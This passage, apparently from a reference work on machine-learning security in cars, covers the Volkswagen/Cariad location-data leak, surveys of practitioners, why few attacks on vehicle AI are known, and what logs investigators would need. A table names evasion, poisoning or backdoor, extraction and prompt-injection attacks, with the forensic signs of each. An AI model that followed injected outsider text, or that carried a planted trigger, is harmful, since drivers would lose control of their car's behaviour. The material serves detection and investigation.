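Among cases close to the subject of this reference, the largest known exposure of drivers' personal data did not involve a machine learning model. In December 2024, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, had left data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas poorly protected in cloud storage for months. For about 460,000 of the cars, the data included precise locations, which could show where the owners lived, worked and spent their free time. An informant had alerted the magazine and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, and the club told the company.

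The leak supports the earlier point that stored trips are a greater privacy risk than a model trained on them. It is also consistent with the finding by Fernández Llorca and colleagues that no private data had leaked directly from automated vehicles, because the data came from a company's storage and the cars weren't automated. In Upstream Security's figures, 68% of the incidents in 2025 involved data or privacy breaches, but these include stolen customer and business records as well as data from cars.

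### What practitioners report

Surveys can reveal attacks that companies never made public. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations in sectors such as cybersecurity, healthcare, banking and government. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. The organisations interviewed most often named poisoning as the attack that would hurt them. Their answers show which attacks they feared, and may partly reflect which attacks were in the news.

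Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), and some reported attacks on models in use. The respondents worried about unreliable decisions, leaked business information and biased models. A later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024), compared the six most studied attacks with the way companies use AI. Every attack was possible in at least some companies, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information that companies seldom give out.

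Practitioners may also miss or misclassify an attack on a model. In a 2022 study, Lukas Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and found that they often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, many engineers see adversarial examples as a performance problem rather than a security problem. An engineer with that view would file a misread sign as a bug and add similar pictures to the training data without telling the security team.

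These surveys covered many industries, and none was designed to represent carmakers. Attack rates from banking, for example, can't be applied to cars, because a bank's fraud detector receives hostile inputs every day from people who want money, while a lane detector may never receive one. The studies are also not fully independent of the review of driving, because Grosse worked on all of them except the first and is one of Fernández Llorca's co-authors.

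### Easier routes or unnoticed attacks

One explanation for the thin record is that criminals have better options, such as ransomware, and no one has shown a way to make comparable money by putting stickers on road signs. In 2025, a ransomware attack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's production for about five weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Automotive Ransomware Attacks Double in a Year* puts the cost to the company at an estimated £108 million a week and the damage to the UK economy at £1.9 billion. Attackers can also work through a supplier. According to *완성차 대신 협력사부터 뚫는다…車 해킹, 공급망 타고 확산* (송, 2026), the 2024 attack on CDK Global, whose software runs car dealerships, disrupted about 15,000 dealers in the United States and Canada and cost them an estimated $1.02 billion.

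Criminals who want to control cars also have easier methods than attacking machine learning. Upstream Security's *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025* (2026) describes attackers who got into a remote-control system through its companion app. They locked owners out of their cars, controlled the ignition and door locks, and demanded a ransom. Employees can also simply take trade secrets. In 2020, a former engineer on Google's self-driving project pleaded guilty to taking a confidential file.

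The other explanation is that attacks happen and nobody recognises them. Someone can peel off a sticker, and a projected image disappears by itself. An owner who copies a model from his car at home leaves no trace that the carmaker can see. A seller who falsifies a battery's health has good reason to keep quiet, and the buyer may mistake the poor range for normal ageing.

A simple calculation shows how much silence can prove. If N attacks take place and each has a probability r of becoming publicly known, independently of the others, then

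chance that no attack becomes known = (1 − r)ᴺ

If r is 50%, five attacks would all stay unknown only about 3% of the time, so having no known attacks is good evidence that there have been very few. If r is 1%, even 300 attacks would all stay unknown about 5% of the time. Nobody has measured r, but it must differ greatly between attacks. Investigators examine a fatal robotaxi crash closely, while a driver whose car briefly shows the wrong speed limit will probably forget about it.

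The lack of known cases is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent attacks that cause serious crashes. It is weak evidence about brief sign errors and falsified battery readings, and almost no evidence about model extraction. For in-cabin assistants, the strength of the evidence is in between, because providers can store and later search every text the model received, but they decide what to publish.

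The first explanation fits organised criminals better, because it matches their motives and the many incidents that became public. It is less convincing for vandals, activists and people who want to harm a particular driver, since they don't need to make money. Both explanations could be true, since attacks on models could be rare and also go unnoticed when they happen.

### What logs would need to record

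Current vehicle recorders weren't designed to show whether someone attacked a car's machine learning. A conventional event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed and braking. The recorder that UN rules require for automated lane keeping logs when the system was active and when it issued a takeover request. Neither has to store camera images. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance since 2021, but an attack that makes a car brake or misread a sign without causing a crash wouldn't lead to such a report.

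Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that the data crash investigators need is often spread over several devices, and that reading it can require the manufacturer's help and special software. They also expect a possible shortage of investigators and note a lack of training in these systems.

| Suspected attack | Records needed | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Raw sensor data, the exact model version, its outputs and the planner's decisions | The error disappears when investigators remove one pattern from the image |
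| Poisoning or backdoor | The origin of each training example, and who labelled or changed it | Wrong labels that share a trigger and come from one source |
| False battery readings | Signed sensor data and an independent capacity test | Readings that changed after they left the sensor |
| Model extraction from a cloud service | Queries and answers for each account | Many unusual queries that cover the range of inputs systematically |
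| Prompt injection | All text the model received, with its source, and every tool call | An action that follows an outsider's text rather than the driver's request |

For a suspected evasion attack, investigators could run the recorded images through the same version of the model, then replace the suspicious pattern with an ordinary surface and run the images again. If the error disappears, the pattern caused it. They should also try random patterns of the same size, since a fragile model will fail on many of them. If the suspicious pattern works far better than the random ones, someone probably designed it to cause the error.

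Records from other cars would also help. Suppose cars normally misread a type of sign once in 100 passes, but 12 of 20 cars misread one sign of that type on the same day. Chance can't plausibly explain that, but dirt or a branch could, so somebody would have to inspect the sign before rain or a road crew cleaned it.

Investigators can't always establish intent, even from complete logs. The Burger King sign had the same effect as an attack, and a paint stain might too. Investigators would need other evidence, such as matching patterns on several signs, a video of the person who put them up, or a demand for money.

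More logging also creates a privacy risk, because a carmaker can leak raw camera recordings and conversations, as Volkswagen did with its customers' locations. A carmaker could reduce this risk by storing only the seconds around an unusual event and encrypting them in the car. But software has to recognise the event as unusual before it saves anything, and a successful attack may look like an ordinary drive. Saving a small random sample of trips that seem normal would capture some of these attacks, though it would also mean keeping recordings of people who were never involved in an incident.
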